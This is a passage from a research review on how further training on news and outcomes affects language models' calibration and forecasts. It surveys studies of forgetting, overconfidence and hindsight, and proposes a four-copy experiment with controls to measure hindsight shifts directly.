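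Öncel and colleagues call these losses forgetting, but a model may never have known some of the answers it lost. If it guessed at random both before and after the update, 25% of true-or-false answers would go from wrong to right and another 25% from right to wrong. The probabilities the model gave the correct answers would help distinguish forgetting from guessing, because a drop from 95% to 5% suggests that the model lost something it knew, while a drop from 51% to 49% does not.

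The study did not report any measure of calibration. If an update raised a model's confidence in an answer it was already giving from 60% to 90%, neither accuracy nor macro-F1 would change. The study shows that updating can improve answers about later events, but it does not show whether the model becomes too confident in those answers.

Repeated updates did little harm by the same measures. Öncel and colleagues split the new text into three six-month portions and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them in order. Its score on events from before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535, and its score on the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost the same as when it was trained on all three portions at once. They attribute this to the overlap between old and new web text. About 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier crawls, so the model was partly training on old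 material again. An update made only of fresh news would have less of this protection.

### Confidence after repeated finetuning

*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tracks a model's uncertainty through successive rounds of training, though with finetuning on labelled tasks instead of continued pretraining. Its main measure is *coverage*, the share of questions for which the model's list of likely answers includes the right one. The list contains every answer whose probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that coverage starts at 90%. They then finetune the model on other tasks and measure coverage again with the same threshold.

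Across five models and seven sequences of tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by only 5.4. In the most extreme case, coverage for Llama 3 8B fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. In one sequence, the models classified news articles about politics, then sports, technology, finance and health. This sequence had the mildest effect of the seven, with average losses of 15.0 points of coverage and 4.4 of accuracy.

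Comparing the loss of coverage with the loss of accuracy can be misleading when accuracy is already near chance. In one example, a model started with 30% accuracy on three-option questions about whether one sentence follows from another, about what guessing gives. A single round of training on an unrelated task cut its coverage on those questions from 87% to 34% but changed its accuracy little, since accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

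Resetting the threshold after each round, using 200 saved examples per task, cut the average loss of coverage to 1.5 points. Shihab and colleagues conclude that the threshold was out of date and that the model had not irreparably lost an ability. The recovery alone doesn't establish this, because resetting the threshold restores coverage for any model. Even a model that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones could reach 90% coverage by listing nearly every possible answer. Shihab and colleagues do not report how long the lists became.

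In their replay experiments, mixing in 5% of the examples from earlier tasks held one model's accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but it still lost 22.8 points of coverage. Similarly, the overlap in web text that preserved accuracy during continued pretraining for Öncel and colleagues may have done little to preserve calibration.

Calibration also depends on what the training data contains. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then finetuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model's calibration worsened as the number of familiar questions in the mixture increased, both on similar questions and on other tests. When all the questions were familiar, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, and the model's average confidence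 in its wrong answers ended up above 85%. With unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

This overconfidence arises because training keeps rewarding a higher probability for the right answer even after the model has learned it. News coverage might have the same effect. An election result is new to the model in the first article and familiar by the hundredth, and much of the later training would then only add confidence. But Wang and colleagues tested questions with fixed answers, and nobody seems to have checked whether this kind of overconfidence carries over to forecasts of open events. Removing familiar material doesn't reliably fix the problem, since deleting a quarter of it improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues' method, which penalises high confidence only on familiar examples, worked better, cutting Llama 3 8B's ECE by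 an average of 57% compared with ordinary finetuning.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, updated T5 language models month by month on news, then tried to adjust each month's weights so that the model would do better on the following year. Averaging the weights from past months made the model do worse, and so did extrapolating, which means continuing in the direction that the weights had last moved. Even when the researchers used future data to choose the best step, it was often smaller than the last one and sometimes negative, meaning that the model would have done better if its weights had moved backwards.

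The one adjustment that helped on news was to shrink the newest weights by multiplying them all by a number below 1. The weights had grown steadily over the monthly updates, and Madaan and colleagues think this growth reflects overconfidence about the present, which shrinking reduces. In a single-layer model, multiplying the weights by 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 0.8, which turns a forecast of 93% into 89% and one of 70% into 66%.

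Shrinking improved the prediction of later news text and news summaries but gave poor results on a second group of tasks, which included classifying satellite images and academic papers. No method beat the newest weights on every task. The evidence about overconfidence is indirect, because Madaan and colleagues inferred it from the size of the weights and the model's error in predicting text. Shrinking's success also wouldn't identify the cause of the overconfidence, because shrinking lowers confidence overall and so could help whatever the cause was.

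### Misremembered precedents

The outcomes a model has learned could also affect its forecasts on open questions through analogy. Its forecast for the March race may draw on what it has learned about similar races, and could be worse if it has the wrong winners for those races.

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested whether a model's memory of resolved questions was related to its error in forecasting similar ones. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models to recall the outcomes of 1,300 resolved Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024, and to say so if they had no memory of an event. For each question to be forecast, they found the ten resolved questions with the most similar wording. They estimated how the squared error of the forecast varied with the model's memory of those ten, controlling for differences between models and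 between questions.

| Memory of the ten similar events | Coefficient | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outcome | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| No memory | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Right outcome, accurate details | 0.015 | 0.030 |

The comparison group is events for which the model remembered the right outcome but got some details wrong. If one of the ten moves from that group to the wrong outcomes, the expected squared error rises by 0.020, which is what a 14-point error adds to an otherwise correct forecast. If the model has no memory of the event instead, the rise is 0.007. Bhaskara and colleagues call the wrong memories confident, by which they mean that the model named an outcome when it could have answered that it had no memory. The model gave less extreme probabilities with these memories than with correct ones.

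The study is observational, as it acknowledges. A model with poor training data on Brazilian politics may misremember past Brazilian elections and forecast the next one badly, even if the false memories did not cause the bad forecast. The link between false memories and bad forecasts disappeared when the study used dissimilar or randomly chosen past events, so it is specific to the topic, but thin coverage of a topic would produce the same pattern. The study nevertheless concludes that failures of memory degrade forecasts and recommends reducing false memories over adding knowledge, though its data do not establish that this would help.

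It is also unclear which forecasts the 0.200 coefficient describes. The methods section refers to events after the models' cutoffs, but the abstract reports the link with forecasting error for resolved questions. A closely related main analysis covers 1,264 questions, nearly as many as the 1,300 that the models had to recall. If the forecasts were for resolved events, the models may have remembered some of those outcomes too, and the coefficient would partly link one memory failure with another. For questions that were still open, Bhaskara and colleagues could only measure how far the forecasts were from the market price. Better memory of similar events predicted a smaller distance on these questions, but they do not report separate results for wrong and missing memories.

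### Which causes the evidence can separate

In principle, the three explanations for the 85% answer imply different patterns of error. Up-to-date articles should correct errors caused by stale knowledge, while a general rise in confidence should also appear in answers to science questions.

| Cause | Open events, no articles | Open events, current articles supplied | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
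| Stale knowledge | Less accurate, sometimes too confident | Mostly corrected | Little change |
| General loss of calibration | Too confident | Too confident | Too confident |
| Belief that events are predictable | Too confident | Too confident | Little change |

The evidence is strongest for stale knowledge. Accuracy falls for later events, rises when a model gets the relevant article, and usually rises after training on newer text. The evidence for a general loss of calibration is also strong. This loss doesn't require learning about events, since Shihab and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both produced it with ordinary classification and exam questions. An overconfident answer about the March race after a news update would therefore not show that the outcomes in the news caused the overconfidence. Chat training could also be the cause, because developers usually repeat it after updating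 a base model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds that chat training worsens calibration whether or not the test uses a chat format.

There is hardly any evidence for or against the idea that a model updated with news learns to treat events as predictable. Training that scored forecasts against outcomes improved calibration on new questions, so learning from outcomes does not have to make a model overconfident. But that training penalises confident wrong forecasts, and training on news reports does not.

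A model with this belief might also react too strongly to new evidence. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that models changed their forecasts much too little when given news in the prompt. They gave small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and compared each change in the model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's. The models' confidence also matched the crowd's poorly. The crowd had access to other news, so it may have had better reasons to change its forecasts. Yuan and colleagues did not train the models on any outcomes, so a model that had learned hundreds of them might react differently.

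## How to measure the effect directly

The most direct test would record a model's forecasts, train the same model on what happened, and then ask it how likely each event had been. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this, though several have done parts of it.

### The closest published tests

Zhang and Stadie came closest to measuring the effect directly with their two copies of a Qwen model, only one of which read the results of past questions. They also measured the original model's probabilities before this training, using the same prompt. The copy that never read the results had a Brier score 0.036 better than the original's on these questions. In a before-and-after comparison, that gain would have looked like an effect of learning the outcomes. Knowing the results improved the score by a further 0.063 on questions with 64 documents and made no measurable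 difference on questions with none.

However, the test measured current beliefs rather than retrospective estimates, and the original model may already have learned some of the outcomes. Its cutoff is given only as "2026", and all the questions used in training had resolved before April of that year. Zhang and Stadie removed the 115 of the 1,103 questions that the model already answered confidently and correctly, but it could have learned the outcomes of others less well.

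*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) compares a model's predictions before and after training in a setting where the true probabilities are known. The model, which is accurate at first, predicts what will happen in a pushing task near a table edge. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the scores of two options into the probability that one beats the other, raised the total probability on events that never happen from 0.8% to about 40%. Training the model to maximise the likelihood of the observed outcomes kept that total at or below 1.4%. The model trained with Bradley–Terry still usually gave the right event the highest probability, so checking only its top answers would have missed most of the damage. The study shows that the training objective alone can make accurate probabilities inaccurate, though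 it doesn't test hindsight.

*Hindcast* (2026) aims to measure the probability a model would have given before the outcome was known. It lets the model retrieve only Reddit content from before the forecast date, which controls what the model reads but not what its weights contain.

### Four copies of one model

A direct experiment could start with any open-weight model that has a reliable cutoff. The events must come after that cutoff, but researchers can use ones that have already resolved instead of waiting for new ones. *ForecastGym* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, is stricter. It ranks only models released before its questions opened, so it doesn't have to rely on stated cutoffs.

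Researchers would first record the original model's forecasts, both with and without a fixed set of articles. *ForecastGym* captures its articles while the questions are still open. It also uses a language model with access to the outcomes to flag any article containing later information, regardless of the date shown on the page.

The prompt and settings must stay the same throughout. When Zhang and Stadie questioned GPT-5 again, its probabilities averaged 2.9 percentage points higher than the forecasts it had submitted to ForecastBench in real time. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was 2.1 points. Zhang and Stadie attribute these differences to how the forecasts were obtained. A shift caused by hindsight could easily be no larger.

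The researchers would then train four copies:

| Copy | Training material |
| --- | --- |
| Reported-outcome | News-style documents that state what happened |
| Scored | The copy's own forecasts, rewarded by comparing them with what happened |
| No-outcome | The same documents as the reported-outcome copy, with the results removed |
| Random-outcome | The same documents, with results assigned at random |

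Even after a result is removed from a document, other details can reveal it. Zhang and Stadie checked their documents with a second language model, which had to answer each question correctly from the version with the result and fail to answer it from the version without. They also randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64. Questions with no documents show how much the training changed the model's answers in general.

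The documents about each event should agree with one another, including in the random-outcome copy. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and direct statements of a claim mattered more for implanting it than how realistic or credible the documents looked.

Researchers could train the scored copy as in *Future-as-Label*, where Turtel and colleagues had the model make four forecasts per event, each limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. They warn that repeated passes store the outcomes, so researchers should train one scored copy for a single pass and another for several.

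### Why one copy needs random outcomes

When a model is trained on true outcomes, better judgment can look like hindsight. Suppose the original model gave each of 100 candidates a 70% chance of winning, and 70 of them won. Suppose also that training makes the reported-outcome copy better at interpreting polls, so that from the October evidence alone it would give the winners an average of 76% and the losers 56%. Its estimates have then moved towards the outcomes by 6 points for winners and 14 for losers, an average of 8.4 points across the 100 candidates, even if it remembers none of the results.

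The random-outcome copy can rule this out, because better judgment about polls does not help predict a random draw. The no-outcome copy cannot, because some of the improvement may come from seeing which forecasts were right. If the random-outcome copy's retrospective estimates move towards the results it read, the reports of those results must have caused the movement, as in Fischhoff's experiments with invented outcomes.

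The odds used to draw the outcomes also matter. If researchers tossed a fair coin for every event, candidates with a 90% chance of winning would lose half the time in the copy's training data, which could distort its forecasts of open events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using a model's own probabilities to sample invented events for training. Here, a candidate with a 70% forecast would have a 70% chance of being reported as the winner. The forecasts used for the draw should come from a separate run. Otherwise, forecasts that were too high by chance would produce extra wins and then fall when the researchers asked again, which would hide part of the shift.

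The size of the effect is then easy to estimate. Suppose that, among events with a 70% forecast, the copy's retrospective estimates average 73% after a reported win and 63% after a reported loss. By Zhang and Stadie's formula for leaked information, the 10-point gap means the reported outcome has a weight of 0.10 in those estimates.

The scored copy needs the same control, with outcomes drawn at random according to the model's own forecast probabilities. The model can't learn anything about the world from these outcomes, because its original forecasts already earn the best average reward. If its forecast for a particular event still moves towards the assigned result, it has memorised something about that result.

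### What to ask each copy

To test whether the earlier probability can be elicited, researchers should ask for it in several ways, each in a new conversation:

- a plain question about how likely the event was in October
- a request for the forecast the model itself would have made then
- the original forecasting prompt, with October's date and articles
- the plain question again, with a log of the original forecast in the prompt

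If the third version recovers the forecast when the first two do not, the copy could still produce the forecast but needed the right context. Any shift that remains when the log is in the prompt is an error. Jia's audit of how dates affect answers is a further check, and it cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced model.

Questions about open events would show whether learning outcomes changes confidence more generally. Zhang and Stadie found such a change, but it was a lean towards "no" rather than a general increase in confidence. In their documents, 83% of the reported outcomes were "no". On later questions that neither copy had trained on, the copy that read these documents gave "yes" a probability 9.7 points lower, on average, than the other copy did. This worsened its Brier score by about 0.028, because "yes" was a more common answer to those questions. Researchers could detect this kind of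 lean by also asking each question in reverse. A copy that gives 60% to a candidate winning and 25% to the same candidate not winning leans towards "no".

Questions about related events test whether a known result affects other estimates through inference. Suppose the October model gave the candidate's party a 50% chance of taking the Senate overall, 60% if the candidate won and about 27% if the candidate lost. A model later trained on the candidate's victory, but not on the Senate result, should put the current chance at 60% and still give 50% as the chance in October. If it gives 60% for October too, that is a hindsight shift, even though no training document gave the Senate result.

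### How many questions it would take

Each question provides a pair of numbers, the recorded forecast and the later estimate of it. Suppose the average shift is 0.03 and the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.03)² ≈ 350

questions, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for that significance level and power. A shift half as large would take four times as many.

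Some of the 0.20 would be noise from sampling. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports that two runs of the same forecasting system, built on Qwen2.5-7B, differed by an average of 0.06 per question. If those differences were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.075. Averaging many runs could then reduce the number of questions needed from 350 to about 300.

Comparing two copies whose changes are independent doubles the number needed from 350 to 700. If the researchers ask five questions about each election and the changes have a correlation of 0.2 within an election, the original 350 rises to 630. Repeating the training also matters, because one unusual run could shift every answer from a copy.

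A more serious problem is that 350 questions are only enough to show that the shift isn't zero. On Dorst's argument, an average shift of 0.02 can be justified if the model can estimate its earlier forecasts only to within about 10 points, assuming that events happen as often as it forecast. Showing that a shift of 0.03 is larger than that would take about 3,100 questions. The no-outcome copy can help determine how large a shift is justified, because its errors against the log show how well a retrained model can estimate the original forecasts without knowing the results.

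### Checking that a copy learned the outcome

A copy with no hindsight shift may simply not have learned the results. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan, provides a way to check. They give a model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The *lookahead propensity* is the probability it gives to the two definite answers:

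P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Llama 3.3 70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, the value averaged about 0.88 for dates in 2020 and stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024.

Gao, Jiang and Yan also tested whether these memories affect forecasts. They had the model classify headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, then measured how well the classification predicted the next day's return. Before the cutoff, the classification predicted returns better when the lookahead propensity was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the propensity added 0.067 percentage points to the predicted difference in returns, which was otherwise about 0.21. They found no such pattern in 2024, but this is weak support for an effect of memory because the propensity barely varied from zero that year.

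In the election experiment, the possible answers would be "yes", "no" and "unknown". The propensity should start near zero, stay there in the no-outcome copy and rise towards 1 in the two copies that read results. The propensity counts a confident wrong answer as much as a right one, so researchers should also check that the probability moves towards the result the copy read. A definite answer can also reflect a general opinion, a problem that Li and colleagues had to allow for in FinCAD. Researchers can ask the original model the same question to see how much of that confidence existed before training.

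The random-outcome copy needs a more thorough check, because its false reports may conflict with other information it has learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures belief in an implanted claim with a multiple-choice question, an open-ended question, and a comparison in which the model is given a true and a false account and must pick the more likely one. The scored copy is never shown a result, so it might answer "unknown" even though its forecast for that event has moved towards the outcome. Researchers should therefore also ask this copy the original forecasting question again.

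Researchers should not drop the questions whose outcomes a copy failed to learn. The easiest outcomes to learn may be the ones to which the model had already assigned the highest probability, so dropping the others could bias the comparison. Randomly varying the number of documents avoids this problem.

### What each pattern would mean

The table assumes that the copies trained on reports learned the results they read.

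| Pattern of results | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| The reported-outcome and random-outcome copies shift under every prompt | The earlier forecast is lost for practical purposes |
| Both shift when asked plainly, but October's date and articles bring back the logged forecasts | The forecast is retained but hard to reach |
| Both shift, but the scored copy does not | The effect depends on what training rewards |
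| The reported-outcome copy shifts, but the random-outcome copy does not | Better judgment rather than hindsight |
| All four copies miss the log by similar amounts, in no consistent direction | Further training in general loses the forecast, whatever the outcomes |
| No copy misses the log by more than a repeat run of the original does | The earlier uncertainty survives |

Mixed results are likely. For example, the scored copy might keep its forecasts after one pass but lose them after five. That would support the view that the effect depends on training, but it would also show that rewarding forecasts is not enough to prevent it.

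The first pattern would not prove that the weights have lost what the model needs to make the forecast, since another prompt might still work. The second pattern would weaken the non-identification argument of Lopez-Lira and colleagues, at least for models and events like those in the experiment.

### Dated models as a comparison

The four copies would learn outcomes in finetuning, whereas most models learn them in pretraining along with everything else. Pretraining two large models that differ only in whether they saw the outcomes would be very expensive. Comparing dated models is cheaper but less precise.

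*DatedGPT* is a series of twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024, all trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens each. A *DatedGPT* poster shows how an election result enters such a series by tracking the probability of "Joe Biden" after the words "The winner of the 2020 U.S. presidential election is President-elect". The probability is 38.3% for the 2020 model. The prompt assumes that somebody has already won, so this figure is not a forecast.

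The series also shows that later text moves a model's judgments towards what happened. The developers had each year's model classify the following year's stock headlines as good, bad or neutral, and compared its answers with those of the newest model. The difference helped predict returns, with each standard deviation of difference adding 0.264 percentage points to the predicted return. This is close to a hindsight shift, but the two models differ by years of training text, not just in whether they know how those shares performed.

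Small models make such comparisons harder to interpret. The *DatedGPT* models with reported scores get about 23% on the MMLU exam, no better than guessing. ChronoGPT, the family of dated models from He and colleagues, showed no clear advantage from later knowledge in the headline test, but it predicted poorly overall and may have been too weak to show one. A weak comparison model can also exaggerate leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the comparison for a Qwen model, their estimate of leakage rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither estimate differed significantly from zero. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues recommend comparison with undated models of similar size.

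Models trained on text from earlier periods show more clearly what a prompt cannot do. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) trained GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters, on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. They had GPT-1914 and GPT-4o continue period texts, then used a classifier to estimate when each continuation was written. On a measure where zero means that the estimated dates are distributed like those of real period prose, GPT-1914 scored 0.006, while GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example in its prompt and 0.350 with twenty. Finetuning a smaller version of GPT-4o on period prose lowered the score to 0.002, but expert readers still picked out the real passage more often than the finetuned model's. GPT-1914 is less coherent than GPT-4o, and imitating a period's style is a different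 skill from judging how likely an event seemed at the time.

Talkie is much larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people interacted with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. The researchers relied mainly on a structured task because Talkie is less coherent in long conversations. They point out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff, so they cannot attribute the effect entirely to Talkie's earlier cutoff.

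Later information, including outcomes, can also get into a dated model through misdated pages or through chat-training examples written by a modern model. *DatedGPT* reduced the second risk by limiting each example to words from a dated source document and a fixed list of function words. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI systems when converting scanned pages to text, because such systems can insert present-day facts.

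Yearly cutoffs are too coarse for the October election. The previous year's model lacks data from most of the campaign, and the same year's training data may include the result. Dated models may be more useful as the starting point for the four copies. Researchers could record the 2019 *DatedGPT* model's forecasts for 2020 and train copies of it on the outcomes straight away, with little risk that its original training data included them. But a model this small may forecast so poorly that researchers would learn little about larger ones from its results.
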